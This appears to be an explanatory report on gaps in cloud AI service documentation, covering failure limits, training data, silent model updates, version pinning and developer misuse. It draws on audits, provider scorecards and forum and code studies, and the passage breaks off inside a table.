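# What Commercial Cloud AI Services Leave Undocumented: Failure Limits, Training Data and Predictable Behaviour

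## What a cloud AI service is and what a developer needs to know about it

A cloud AI service is a trained machine-learning model that a company (the provider) runs on its own computers and that other people's software calls over the internet. The developer, who may be one programmer or a whole firm, builds an application that uses the service. The application sends a picture, a recording or some text to an endpoint (a web address plus a model name) and gets back labels, a transcript or a reply. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell image services this way, and OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to large language models.

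A cloud AI service spares the developer from collecting data and training a model. She has only black-box access, which means she can send inputs and see outputs but cannot inspect the model or its training data. Anything else she learns about the model comes from the provider's documentation or her own testing. Providers document file formats, prices and quotas in detail, but they often write much less about which inputs the model gets wrong, what data it was trained on, and when it changes.

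*Losing Confidence in Quality* (Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues, 2019), a study led from Deakin University in Australia, describes a hypothetical developer called Rosa who is building a photo-sharing app. She wants it to sort pictures into day and night or indoors and outdoors, write a short description of each, and find every photo that contains a dog or a particular friend. She knows ordinary programming but little machine learning, so she uses a cloud service instead of building her own model. She assumes that the big image services agree with each other, so she could switch provider by changing a few lines of code. She also assumes that a photo that returns "dog" today will still return "dog" in ten weeks, when her app is in use. Her experience supports both assumptions, since Amazon's and Google's file storage services do much the same thing, as do the text-handling libraries on Android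 and iOS.

### One photo, from upload to labels

Suppose Rosa starts with Rekognition, the image service of Amazon's cloud division, AWS. According to AWS's *DetectLabels* reference page, her app sends a JPEG or PNG file, or a pointer to one in Amazon's storage, and may add a maximum number of labels and a minimum confidence score. The service returns a list of labels with confidence scores. For a picture of a lighthouse by the sea, AWS gives the example of "lighthouse" at 98.4629, "rock" at 79.2097 and "sea" at 75.061. A picture of a tulip might return "flower", "plant" and "tulip", all at 99.0562, and Rosa's code has to choose among them. The response also includes broader parent categories for each label, boxes around some of the objects, and the version number of the model that produced the labels. The request has no field for choosing that version.

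AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* define the confidence score as the probability that a prediction is correct. If that held for Rosa's photos, four in five of the labels scored 80 would be right. But a score can be well above or below the actual share of correct answers, so she can find out only by checking a few hundred of those labels by hand. The default cut-off is also uncertain, because the FAQs give it as 50 and the reference page gives it as 55.

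Google's service does the same job but returns its results in a different format. In Google Cloud's example, it labels a street scene "Street" at 0.87, "Snapshot" at 0.85, "Town" at 0.85, "Night" at 0.80 and "Alley" at 0.71. Scores run from 0 to 1, and each label has an opaque identifier, but the results don't include a model version. Rosa's first assumption fails here, because services often give the same image different top labels. Cummaudo and colleagues sent one photo to three services and got "carrot", "indoor" and "spoon" as the top labels. Across their photo sets, all three services shared a top label on fewer than one image in twenty. Those three labels could all be correct, but differences like these can still break a search for "dog" when Rosa moves from one service to another.

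A developer cannot see most of what produced the labels. Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Cloud Computer Vision Pain-Points*, list the training data, the training algorithm and the evaluation procedure among the things these services hide, and add that many lacked a properly versioned endpoint. The label vocabulary was also hidden in 2019, but AWS (2021) has since published the complete list of labels that Rekognition can return. According to AWS's *Image specifications*, Rekognition also resizes each image internally before the model processes it, so the same picture uploaded at 1024×768 and at 640×480 pixels may get slightly different labels.

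### One request to a language model

Rosa needs a language model that accepts images to produce the written descriptions. Her app sends a model name, an instruction such as "Describe this photo in one sentence", and the photo, and gets a sentence back.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, as it stood in October 2026, gives developers exact usage limits and prices. The model accepts up to 922,000 tokens (the word fragments providers use to count text) and returns up to 128,000. Input costs $10 per million tokens and output costs $50. Customers on the lowest tier may make 5,000 requests a minute. The only information the page gives about the training data is a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026.

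The developer gets no confidence score. Some language models can return the probability of each token they produced, which is a rough substitute. However, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* guide tells developers to remove the setting that requests these probabilities whenever reasoning is on, and reasoning cannot be turned off in GPT-6 Astra.

Other parts of the system may also shape the sentence. A provider can place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, ahead of Rosa's own. It can also filter inputs and outputs, and route her request to one of several copies or versions of the model. OpenAI says in the guide that its systems monitor GPT-6 Astra for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what its makers intend. Neither document mentions a provider's system prompt, output filters or routing, so Rosa cannot tell from either one whether any of these apply to her.

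The model version is also hard to determine. Providers offer snapshots, which are dated versions meant to stay fixed, and aliases, which are names the provider may later point to a newer model. OpenAI's page says that snapshots let a developer lock in a version, but it lists only one name, `gpt-6-astra`, which has no date.

### Why a learned function has no full specification

By comparison, the substring function that Rosa uses every day has a specification that determines every output, including failures. Given a text of length n and two positions i and j, with 0 ≤ i ≤ j ≤ n, the function returns the characters from position i up to but not including position j. Positions 7 to 13 of "border collie" give "collie" on every phone, and will next year too. Anyone who gets "colli" instead can show which rule the program broke. If j is larger than n, Java raises an error.

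An image labeller comes about differently. Engineers collect training images x₁, x₂, … with labels y₁, y₂, … and adjust the model's parameters θ to make the total error on those examples small:

minimise over θ: Σₖ loss(f_θ(xₖ), yₖ)

Rosa's photo does not appear in that sum. The finished function's output for it depends on which images the engineers collected, how people labelled them, and how the model generalises from them to hers. Cummaudo and colleagues ask what programming would be like if someone had built substring this way, so that it returned the expected answer only with some probability. A programmer would have to test it on the kinds of text she cares about and decide what to do with doubtful results, as Rosa must with her photos.

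The provider could not give her a complete list of failures even if it wanted to. A colour image of 640×480 pixels has 921,600 values, each with 256 possible settings, so there are roughly 10 to the power of 2.2 million different images. Nobody can test them all, and for most real photos a person has to judge the right label. The failures do not follow a short rule either. Cummaudo and colleagues cite one experiment in which added noise led Google's service to misclassify pictures, and another in which pasting a foreign object into a scene, such as a cartoon elephant, completely changed a model's output.

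A developer can estimate a service's error rates by testing it. For example, they could collect 1,000 night-time photos of dogs, have people confirm that each shows a dog, send them to the service and count the misses. If it misses 80, the estimated miss rate is 8 percent, with a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points at the 95 percent confidence level (1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / 1,000)). The same test works for daylight photos, small dogs at the back of the frame and blurred pictures. Each estimate holds only for photos like those in the sample and for the model version tested, but Rosa could plan around it.

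Providers can readily produce these numbers. When Google offered developers a new text-recognition model for testing in October 2021, Google Cloud's *Service announcements* included graphs showing, for the current and new models, how many correct characters fell below each confidence threshold and how many wrong ones stayed above it. These graphs help a developer reset a threshold, but they don't show separate results for different kinds of image, such as clean scans and crumpled receipts.

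### Usage limits and failure limits

Documentation uses the word "limit" for two different things. A usage limit restricts the number of requests, file size or format. A failure limit marks the kinds of input or use for which the model's output is unreliable. The two differ most in what happens when an application crosses them.

Google Cloud's published usage limits include 20 MB per image and 16 images per request. A file over 20 MB produces an error, according to Google Cloud's *Supported image formats and dimensions*, so Rosa's app detects the problem immediately. The same document recommends at least 640×480 pixels and warns that smaller images can lower accuracy. The service still returns labels for a smaller image, without an error, and some of them may be wrong.

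Amazon's figures show how wide the gap can be between the images a service accepts and those it handles reliably. Rekognition accepts images as small as 80 pixels a side, but the AWS FAQs warn that it is more likely to miss faces and objects in images below 320×240. AWS also advises that the smallest object should measure at least 5 percent of the image's shorter side, which is 45 pixels in a 1600×900 photo. A photo of that size containing a dog 30 pixels high would meet every usage limit but fall outside this advice. The error codes for the labelling request cover oversized files, wrong formats, missing permissions and too many requests, but none indicates that a label is probably wrong. When Cummaudo and colleagues sent a service a single white pixel, it returned labels including "microwave oven", with confidences between 51 and 95 percent.

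Providers do publish some failure limits, but not always under the heading a developer would expect. AWS states in its FAQs that Rekognition's video analysis is untested on footage that is black-and-white, infrared or shot in extreme lighting, which is useful to anyone with a security camera. Under "Limitations", OpenAI's GPT-6 guide lists only unsupported reasoning settings and regional restrictions on its faster modes. Problems with the model's behaviour, such as stopping to ask questions when the user expected it to continue, appear further down as prompting advice.

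### Four reasons why the answer changes

Rosa's second assumption was that the same photo would keep getting the same answer. That assumption can be wrong for four unrelated reasons, and she would need to respond differently to each.

**Random sampling.** A language model computes a score zᵢ for every possible next token i, turns the scores into probabilities, and usually draws one token at random. The probability of token i is exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), where T is a setting called temperature. A T close to zero makes the top-scoring token nearly certain, so for years developers lowered T to get steadier answers. OpenAI now tells them to remove the setting for GPT-6 Astra. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, the service accepts the request but ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter, an intermediary that passes requests on to many providers' models. Rosa's code could therefore set the temperature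 to zero with no effect and no error to warn her.

**Numerical variation in serving.** Computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the last digits of the sum. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A busy server may group requests differently from one moment to the next and so add the same numbers in a different order. The effect on image labels is normally trivial. In one of the services that Cummaudo and colleagues tracked, when the top label stayed the same but its score changed, the median change was about 0.00000006. They attributed this to statistical noise, but the size also fits rounding, since it equals the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers just below 1. A difference that small can matter more in a language model, because it can determine which of two almost equally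 likely tokens is chosen, and every later token depends on that choice.

A provider can replace the model behind a service without changing the interface, and Google Cloud's *Vision release notes* record many such replacements. In August 2024 Google introduced a new labelling model, which developers could try for 90 days before it became the default. The old one then stayed available on request for another 90 days. In February 2020 Google stopped returning the labels "man" and "woman" and began returning "person", so an app that searched for "woman" would have stopped finding it in new results, without receiving an error. Google upgraded its text-recognition model on 2 May 2022, went back to the old one on 5 May because of a bug, and upgraded again on 20 May. Amazon states in its FAQs that it updates its labelling models "frequently", and it added 600 labels in a single release.

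These changes were announced. A silent update materially affects a service's behaviour without public disclosure, and outsiders can't easily tell one from a false alarm. In *Model changes*, a thread on a Google developer forum, a programmer reported that objects the service used to locate had disappeared from its results. The reply pointed to the release notes, which showed no change to the default model.

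Fixing the version helps where the provider allows it. Rosa's feature for finding friends has some protection because a stored collection of faces stays on the face model with which the developer created it, according to an answer in *AWS Rekognition Algorithm Changes*, a thread on AWS's question site. For language models, the *Backward compatibility* section of OpenAI's API reference from the GPT-4o period classes changes in behaviour between snapshots as non-breaking and advises developers to pin a version and write their own tests. However, pinned versions expire. In July 2026 OpenAI gave users six months' notice that it would remove older audio models and snapshots, according to its *Deprecations* page.

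**The system around a model can change** while the model stays the same. In March 2021 Google switched off the automatic rotation of photos in its text-recognition feature. On 22 June 2026 OpenRouter began passing newer Claude models a reasoning-effort setting that it had previously ignored. A developer who had already been including that setting could have seen different answers that day from the same request and the same model. A revised system prompt or a stricter filter would have the same effect.

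Rosa can narrow down the cause with a fixed set of test photos. If she sends the same photo ten times in a minute and the answers differ, the likely reason is sampling or rounding, though routing between different versions would look the same. If the answers stay the same within a day but differ a month later, the model or the system around it has probably changed. A version number returned with each answer helps her tell which.

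### What Rosa should ask before she relies on the service

Some providers answer part of this in model cards, short documents on a model's intended use, tested performance and limits. Whatever the format, these are the answers she needs:

- Which labels can the service return, and does "border collie" always come with "dog"?
- On phone photos like her users', how often does it miss a dog or report one that is not there, and how do those rates change at night, indoors, or when the dog is small?
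- Among labels scored above 90, what share is correct?
- Where did the training images come from, who selected and labelled them, and under what rights did the provider use them?
- Which inputs will the service accept and then handle badly, and which uses does the provider advise against?
- Which model version produced a given answer, can she keep that version, and until what date?
- Will the provider tell her before it changes the model, the filters or the image processing, and can she run the old and new versions side by side?
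- For the written descriptions, what reaches the model besides her own instruction, and how far will the sentence vary if she sends the same photo twice?

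## What the published documentation contains: content analyses and scorecards

Rosa would first look for these answers in the provider's documentation. Researchers have checked this documentation against lists of what it should contain, and the results depend heavily on the list. In 2019 the big image services did fairly well on a list drawn from studies of ordinary software. In 2026 language model providers scored, on average, less than half the available marks on a list about how they version, change and retire their models. Neither list covers how often a model is wrong in everyday use or what data the provider trained it on.

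### Thirty-four things that good documentation contains

Developers use a cloud AI service through an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that one program can send to another. In *Requirements of API Documentation*, Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues (2020) therefore began with existing research on documenting APIs of any kind. A database search in May 2019 returned 4,501 results, which they narrowed to 21 studies, the oldest from 1998. They drew 34 categories of content from those studies and grouped them into five dimensions.

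| Dimension | Categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| How to use the API | 12 | Quick-start guides, code samples, tutorials, error codes, release notes |
| Why the API is designed as it is | 7 | Purpose, success stories, limitations |
| Concepts behind the API | 3 | Definitions of technical terms |
| Support | 6 | FAQs, troubleshooting hints, diagrams, licensing |
| Presentation | 6 | Search, links to related pages, a consistent look |

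Cummaudo and colleagues then asked developers which categories they value. Each respondent rated one statement per category from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Half the statements had negative wording, to catch people who agree with everything. An answer r counts as (r − 1)/4 for a positive statement and (5 − r)/4 for a negative one, and a category's score is the average over all respondents. Two answers of 5 and one of 3 to a positive statement give a score of (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3, or 0.83.

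The 104 respondents' ratings placed 28 of the 34 categories in the top two of five bands, and none in the bottom two. Limitations reached the top band, but that result is less reliable than the others. Respondents were rating the statement that it is important to know an API's limitations, and few people would disagree with that. Thirteen people left the survey unfinished, and Cummaudo and colleagues consider their responses valid for every category except this one, where they differed too much from the rest. The survey also asked about web APIs in general, not AI services, and 22 of the respondents worked in the research group of Cummaudo and colleagues.

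Between 14 and 18 March 2019, the team saved the documentation of Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's image services. The lead author marked each category as present, partly present or absent. Code samples, tutorials and overviews were mostly present, and Google and Microsoft had quick-start guides for several programming languages. None of the three had diagrams showing how the parts of the service fit together, or quick links between related components. Only Amazon offered troubleshooting hints, and only for video, not still images.

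The problems with the release notes mattered more than a missing diagram, which slows a developer down but has little to do with the model. Amazon's release notes covered only major releases and had not changed since 2017, although the same group had already found that the services' answers were changing.

### What counted as a limitation

The category "limitations on what the API can/cannot provide" comes close to Rosa's question about inputs that the service accepts and then handles badly. Cummaudo and colleagues included usage limits in this category. They found the most detail on Amazon's limits page, which gave the maximum number of faces or words the service could detect in an image, the permitted image sizes and the file types. They found the other two services' limits scattered through the reference pages. They advised providers to put all maximum and minimum input requirements on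 one page, and added that developers would also want to know which labels a service can return.

A page of quotas could therefore earn a provider credit for documenting its limitations. The 2019 check did find some advice about failure limits, but under best practices. Amazon's advice there covered, for example, the angle of the face in pictures meant for face recognition.

None of the 34 categories covers where the training data came from or how often the service is wrong. The category for errors covers error codes, such as the one for an oversized file. A provider could satisfy all 34 and still not tell Rosa how the service handles dogs at night. These topics are missing because none of the 21 underlying studies is about a hosted AI model, and a conventional library has no training data to describe. The check is good evidence that these providers were not careless about documentation in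 general. They had written a great deal, but most of it was the kind of documentation written for conventional functions, such as one that extracts a substring.

### How Microsoft and OpenAI describe failure now

Usage limits are still the most exact part of the documentation. By default, AWS lets an account send 50 requests a second to each Rekognition image operation in its Oregon region, but only 5 in Ohio. Microsoft's *Azure Vision API Frequently Asked Questions*, in the edition for its Chinese cloud, gives a file limit of 4 MB for most features in version 3.2 and 20 MB in version 4.0. It also lists 429 as the error code for too many requests. AWS is much vaguer about quality. Its warning about images below 320×240 pixels also covers inappropriate content, but doesn't include an estimate of how much more the service misses, which someone using Rekognition to screen thumbnails would need.

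Microsoft's *image analysis transparency note* goes well beyond quotas. Like Amazon's service cards, it is a document about what the model is for and where it falls short. Microsoft tells developers not to use the service for medical diagnosis, for verifying people's identity from biometric markers, or for classifying age or gender. It also describes particular weaknesses:

- Image search always returns something. A user who looks for dogs playing in the backyard may get pictures of people if the collection contains no dogs.
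- The model has learned to associate names with stereotypical genders and ethnicities, and may match a private citizen's name to pictures of a celebrity.
- Video search has a limited grasp of motion, so a search for "a person falling" may give inaccurate results.

These are true failure limits. If Rosa built her dog search on Microsoft's image search, she would know to set her own cut-off for a match.

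She would not get an error rate from the note's section on accuracy. Microsoft uses it to explain two measures, precision and recall, and to tell developers how to work them out for themselves. Precision is the share of the returned labels that are right, and recall is the share of the things actually present that the service finds:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

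recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

Suppose 200 of Rosa's test photos contain a dog. The service labels 150 photos "dog", and 135 of those labels are correct. Precision is 135/150, or 90 percent, and recall is 135/200, or 67.5 percent. If her users searched for "dog", about nine in ten results would show one, but about a third of their dog photos would be missing. A higher confidence cut-off usually improves precision but lowers recall. Microsoft uses a photo-sharing app as its example of a product whose developer might prefer precision.

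Microsoft recommends that developers collect images, have people label them and test the service on those, because the prebuilt models might not suit their purpose. This is sound advice, since Microsoft's own test photos may look nothing like Rosa's. But published figures would still help her decide which services to test, and a provider can supply some, as Google did in 2021 with graphs for its text-recognition model. In defining the model behind version 4.0, the note gives the quantity of training data, billions of text-image pairs, but not the source.

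OpenAI's developer guide to GPT-6 has little on failure limits beyond some prompting advice. Language model providers publish most of their test results in system cards or model cards that accompany a release. Some are very long, such as Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7, which has more than two hundred pages. How useful a card is to a developer depends on whether it describes the model that answers her requests.

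### Scoring providers on how they report change

Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined that connection in *Silent Updates*. Their Silent Updates Scorecard, from August 2026, covers nine providers, which sell access to their own models, and seven hosts, which run other companies' models for customers. It has 29 questions for providers and four separate ones for hosts. The provider questions cover version names, change logs, differences between chatbot and API, retirement of old models, safety evaluations, reproducibility, and support for outside monitoring.

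One person scored all the answers, using public documents and ordinary API access. Each score is supported by a source, a date and a quoted passage, and the evidence has more than 270 entries in total. Where every provider scored zero, Abraham and Bucknall looked for counterexamples. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified each score and whether similar evidence had received similar scores. That check should catch mistakes, but it is weaker than having a second person score everything independently, and it doesn't measure how often two raters would agree.

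The nine providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4 percent.

| Provider | Points | Percent of applicable maximum | Publishes safety measurements | Terms may restrict outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 23 | 62.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | 22 | 62.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | 20 | 54.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Google | 18 | 48.6 | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | 15 | 40.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral | 15 | 40.5 | No | Yes |
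| DeepSeek | 15 | 40.5 | No | No |
| AI21 | 12 | 34.3 | Yes | No |
| Meta | 8 | 21.6 | Yes | No |

Cohere ranks second on points but first on percentage because two of the questions did not apply to it, as it has no comparable consumer chatbot. Meta came last partly because its hosted API was available only as a preview or through a waiting list for parts of the study.

The scorecard's totals are less useful than the individual answers. Three of the six questions about retiring models ask for a number of days and can earn up to three points each, so retirement policy accounts for as many as 12 of the 37 points. The link between safety evaluations and the models in service accounts for 7. A provider can rank higher by giving long notice of retirements while saying little about what it changes in the meantime. The scorecard does not cover training data, but a separate rating, the Foundation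 Model Transparency Index, does.

The evidence is also limited by its date, since much of it comes from documents that Abraham and Bucknall consulted in May 2026. Their main examples are GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, not the models developers are adopting at the end of the year.

### Four ways the record breaks down

Abraham and Bucknall group the recurring gaps into four failure modes, the mildest of which concerns model names. All nine providers offer model names that contain a version or a date, but only five document a name that a developer can pin. Only two publish which snapshot each alias currently points to. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, kept the name `deepseek-chat` in service for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. An application that used the name throughout would have run on a series of different models without any change to its code.

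Since Claude 4.6, Anthropic has given fixed snapshots names without dates. Rosa therefore also cannot tell from the name `gpt-6-astra` whether it is a snapshot or an alias, and needs OpenAI to state which it is.

Change logs have a different weakness. Eight of the nine providers keep one, and most record new models and price changes. Only three or four describe changes in how a model already in service behaves (Abraham and Bucknall give both figures), and two flag changes that affect safety, such as a stricter filter. Two publish the log in a form that software can read. With the others, Rosa would have to keep checking a web page, and she would mostly learn about models she does not use.

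A developer may also try out a model in the provider's chatbot before she writes any code. Seven of the nine providers run both a chatbot and an API, and none of them discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses. Only Mistral includes updates to the chatbot's model in its developer change log. If Rosa's photos get good descriptions in the chatbot and poor ones through the API, she cannot find out whether the cause is a different snapshot, system prompt or filter.

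The most serious gap is the missing link between safety evaluations and the models in service. Seven providers publish quantitative safety measurements, and six compare successive versions, but Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that lets an outsider trace an API response to an evaluation of the model that produced it. They call this link a chain of custody, a term from the handling of legal evidence.

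OpenAI's forty-page system card for GPT-5 reports results for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, but the API offers dated snapshots such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. The card does not match these labels to the snapshots, so a developer who pins the August snapshot, as OpenAI advises, does not know which of the published results apply to it.

Anthropic comes closest to a complete chain. It documents fixed model names, and its card for Claude Opus 4.7 records that the evaluations ran on the final released snapshot. Some results are still hard to attribute to the released model, because Anthropic reports the highest score among several internal versions, including versions with the safeguards removed. This is a cautious choice for tests of dangerous capabilities because it shows the worst case, but it makes the score less useful to someone who wants to know how the model on sale behaves.

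Abraham and Bucknall nevertheless gave Anthropic no point for the full link from response to evaluation. Their written criterion is whether an outsider can map a response to the right evaluation using public information. In practice, they also required a way to verify that the model, system prompt and filters in service are the ones Anthropic tested. A more lenient rater might have accepted a fixed name and a card about that snapshot. Nobody passes on the stricter reading, because the version name in a response is only the provider's word. The score of zero out of nine is therefore partly due to how strictly they applied the criterion. The GPT-5 example does not depend on that strictness, because the published names there do not match.

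All nine also scored zero on linking their content policy to particular model versions. This matters less to Rosa, because usage policies mostly set out what customers may do with a service, and there is no obvious reason for that to change with every version.

Even a complete chain would give Rosa only part of what she needs. The measurements that Abraham and Bucknall cite cover refusals, malicious use, weapons and child safety. They matter to regulators and to anyone whose app is open to the public, but Rosa could not learn from them how often the model puts a dog into a photo of a cat.

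### The same model from a different host

Many developers use a model through a host instead of the company that made it, in which case two sets of documentation apply. The hosts' scores look better than the providers' but are less informative, because a four-point scale cannot separate the hosts much. Six of the seven hosts scored three out of four, and Fireworks AI scored two.

The same model can have different retirement dates and content filters depending on which service hosts it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's hosting service, Bedrock, listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Microsoft applies a content filter by default to the OpenAI models it hosts, and OpenAI's own API does not have that filter. A developer who reads OpenAI's documentation but calls Microsoft's service could encounter behaviour that the documentation does not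 describe.

Hosts may also store a model's parameters at lower precision to save memory and computation. This practice, called quantization, can change the model's answers. Together AI is the only one of the seven that discloses the number format for each model. It serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the MXFP4 format, while Groq serves the same model at a precision it does not disclose. Replicate identifies each version by a content hash, a short code computed from the files that changes if the files change. Anyone who records the hash during a test can request the same version later.

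Abraham and Bucknall take these two cases as proof that precise disclosure is feasible and that its absence elsewhere is a choice. The argument is convincing for number formats, since a host knows which format it uses and can write it down. It is less convincing for full verification, because even if a company with secret parameters published a hash for every snapshot, outsiders would have to trust that the hash belonged to the model answering their requests.

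### A second audit with the same result

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, audits the public documentation of seven model developers and six hosts. To pass, a provider's documentation had to identify the exact version the provider evaluated, show through the API which version was in service, and explain when a change in behaviour would lead to a new evaluation or narrow earlier safety claims. None of the 13 met the full standard.

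The two audits agree, but one may have grown out of the other, so it is safer not to count them as independent confirmations until their relationship is clear. They share terms, including "silent updates" and "chain of custody", and address nearly the same question about similar companies. However, Abraham and Bucknall do not cite the conference audit, and the two audits use different samples and criteria.

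The conference audit adds four small experiments on running services. One examined answers that steer the user towards safety without refusing the request, which a count of refusals would miss. Another compared different endpoints serving DeepSeek V3, and a third compared languages within one deployment. The last repeated a deterministic test over 30 days. Behaviour could vary with the type of response, the endpoint, the language and the date. The experiments could not establish why, because the documentation did not link any of the services to a specific evaluated version.

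### Contract terms that discourage testing

If the documentation does not answer Rosa's questions, she can test the service herself or rely on someone else's published test results. Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of service of six of the nine providers may restrict such testing. Only Cohere's terms do so explicitly, prohibiting access "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five providers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, restrict customers from using their services to build competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall argue that a provider could plausibly stretch such language to cover benchmarking.

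As evidence of the risk, Abraham and Bucknall cite Anthropic's decision in July 2025 to cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause about competing products. According to the press reports they cite, benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns. But OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the episode does not show that a provider would treat a university group or a small app developer the same way. These clauses probably affect research more through uncertainty than through enforcement, since a researcher who cannot tell whether a comparison is allowed may decide not to publish it. Abraham and Bucknall propose both legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest and rules on which changes a provider must disclose.

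Clauses about competing products should not affect Rosa much, because her private test of 1,000 photos is hardly an attempt to build a rival model. But hosts also have terms, and Together AI's prohibit "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

The last column of the table also shows that a provider's total score is a poor guide to its openness to testing. DeepSeek, AI21 and Meta, the only three providers without restrictions on testing, all score in the lower half. Cohere has the highest percentage and the most explicit restriction. A developer might reasonably prefer a provider that publishes less documentation but allows more outside testing.

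### Whether the documents are true, and whether developers use them

A checklist can establish that a statement exists, but not that it is correct. A reviewer of Rekognition's documentation could tick a box for explaining the confidence score even if AWS's definition did not hold for real photos. A provider also earns its point for a log of behaviour changes whether the log lists all of them or only those the provider chose to mention. Scores can also understate what a provider does. Abraham and Bucknall stress that a zero means they found no public evidence of a practice, and that a provider may still follow it internally.

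These studies also do not observe anyone reading the documents. The 2020 survey recorded what developers believe they value, which can differ from what they open when an application goes wrong. Cummaudo and colleagues suggested a more direct test, in which half of a group of developers would build something using a service's existing documentation and half would use an improved version. The researchers would then compare how the two halves did on the same tasks.

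## What developers ask and get wrong: forum posts and application code

Developers' forum questions and published code show many problems in how they use AI services. Users of the big image, text and speech services asked what a score meant, called the wrong function and ignored size limits. Some of these problems arose because the provider left something out, but others occurred even though the provider had explained the point.

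### Questions about image services

In June 2019, Cummaudo and colleagues searched Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, for posts about the image services of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM. The search returned 1,425 questions, the oldest from 2012. The team sorted them using two existing schemes, one for complaints about documentation and another, from a study of Android developers, for programming questions of any kind.

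The resulting percentages are easy to misread because they are shares of classifications, not posts. To test consistency, the team classified 50 of the posts nine times each and kept all 450 results in the totals. It classified the other 1,375 posts once each, so the 50 posts account for about a quarter of the 1,825 classifications. The percentages for the two schemes also have different bases. The published figures are consistent with 188 classifications under the documentation scheme and 1,579 under the general one.

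| Scheme | Category | Share | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation (188) | Incomplete | 47.87% | 90 |
| | Hard to read or use | 23.94% | 45 |
| | Incorrect | 22.87% | 43 |
| General (1,579) | Errors, usually with an error message | 32.05% | 506 |
| | How to use a function | 22.29% | 352 |
| | Behaviour differs from what the developer expected | 16.34% | 258 |
| | Advice on good practice | 15.14% | 239 |
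| | Concepts and limitations | 11.02% | 174 |
| | Change in the service | 1.08% | 17 |

Complaints about incomplete documentation make up nearly half of a small group, and about 5 percent of all 1,825 classifications. The complaints are often specific. One developer asked, "Does anybody know if Google has published their full list of labels". Another wrote of a confidence score, "it's now not so clear to me what 'score' actually means."

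Developers rarely ask about changes in a service, perhaps because the changes are hard to notice. A developer who gets a strange result today may not know that last month's result was different, and would then report it as an unexpected result or an error.

### Whether better documentation would answer them

Cummaudo and colleagues conclude that better documentation could resolve most of the issues. Their own check on the classifications gives reason for caution. They measured agreement between raters with kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

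κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The raters reached 0.295 for the general scheme and 0.148 for the documentation scheme. If chance alone would make two raters agree on 30 percent of posts, these values mean they agreed on about 51 and 40 percent. With agreement this low, another team could easily have arrived at a figure other than 47.87 percent.

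Much of the disagreement came from allowing only one label per post in each scheme. For example, one developer asked whether Google's service could return labels in Spanish. Cummaudo and colleagues cite this post first as a question about usage and later as a sign that the documentation lacked detail, and both readings are reasonable.

The conclusion about documentation rests partly on ratings by the first author, who placed the 50 repeatedly classified posts on two scales from education research that rank how deep an understanding a question shows. Most posts ranked low, and the team assumed that low-ranking questions were the ones documentation could answer. On one scale, 34.74 percent of the questions needed more than documentation, and on the other 11.84 percent did. These figures are a weak basis for saying "most", because they differ threefold and only one person did the rating. The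 low-ranking posts also include one from a developer whose computer could not find one of Google's software modules, a problem that documenting training data or failure limits would not have solved.

Cummaudo and colleagues reply that developers who don't know how these models work also don't know what the documentation should tell them, so they ask about a symptom. That is plausible, and it would explain why so few posts mention documentation. But by that reasoning, almost any question could count as a documentation problem. The posts do support the narrower claim that some developers looked for particular facts, such as the label list or the meaning of a score, and did not find them.

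### Misuses in 360 applications

Published code shows mistakes that the developer never noticed. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Are Machine Learning Cloud APIs Used Correctly?*, examined 360 open-source applications that make substantial use of Google's or Amazon's AI services, 120 each for vision, language and speech. They found these by going through about 1,200 projects, and studied the versions of 1 August 2020. When they suspected a misuse, they ran the application, or part of it, to see whether calling the service differently gave better, faster or cheaper results.

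About 69 percent of the applications contained at least one misuse. (The paper's text gives 247 such applications and its table gives 249.) The misuses vary widely in harm, and most of the 69 percent comes from missing input checks and oversized images, which cause crashes and delays. The misuses that made answers less accurate affected at most 39 applications, or 11 percent.

One of those 39 is Whats-In-Your-Fridge, an application that photographs the inside of a refrigerator and suggests recipes. It needs a list of the items on the shelves, but the developer called image classification, which describes the picture as a whole, instead of object detection, which labels each object it finds. A photo of milk, eggs and half a cabbage might come back as "refrigerator" and "food", labels that would be almost useless for finding recipes. The service reports no error, because classification is what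 the application requested. The developer sees poor results and may well blame the model. Of the 57 applications that used either function, 5 used the wrong one.

The second case is Google's sentiment function, which returns two numbers for a text. The score runs from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the magnitude, which starts at 0 and has no upper limit, measures how strong the emotion is. According to Google's documentation, a text was neutral if either number was close to zero, and otherwise the sign of the score determined whether it was positive or negative. JournalBot, a diary application, checked only whether the score was below zero. A diary entry about buying socks, which had a score of −0.05, would therefore have triggered a message that the writer "might not be going through the best of time". Of 62 applications that used the function, 24 made this kind of mistake.

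### Which misuses go back to the documentation

Wan and colleagues group the misuses into eight anti-patterns, or recurring bad solutions. For several, they record what a developer could have read at the time.

| Anti-pattern | Applications affected | What the documentation offered |
|---|---|---|
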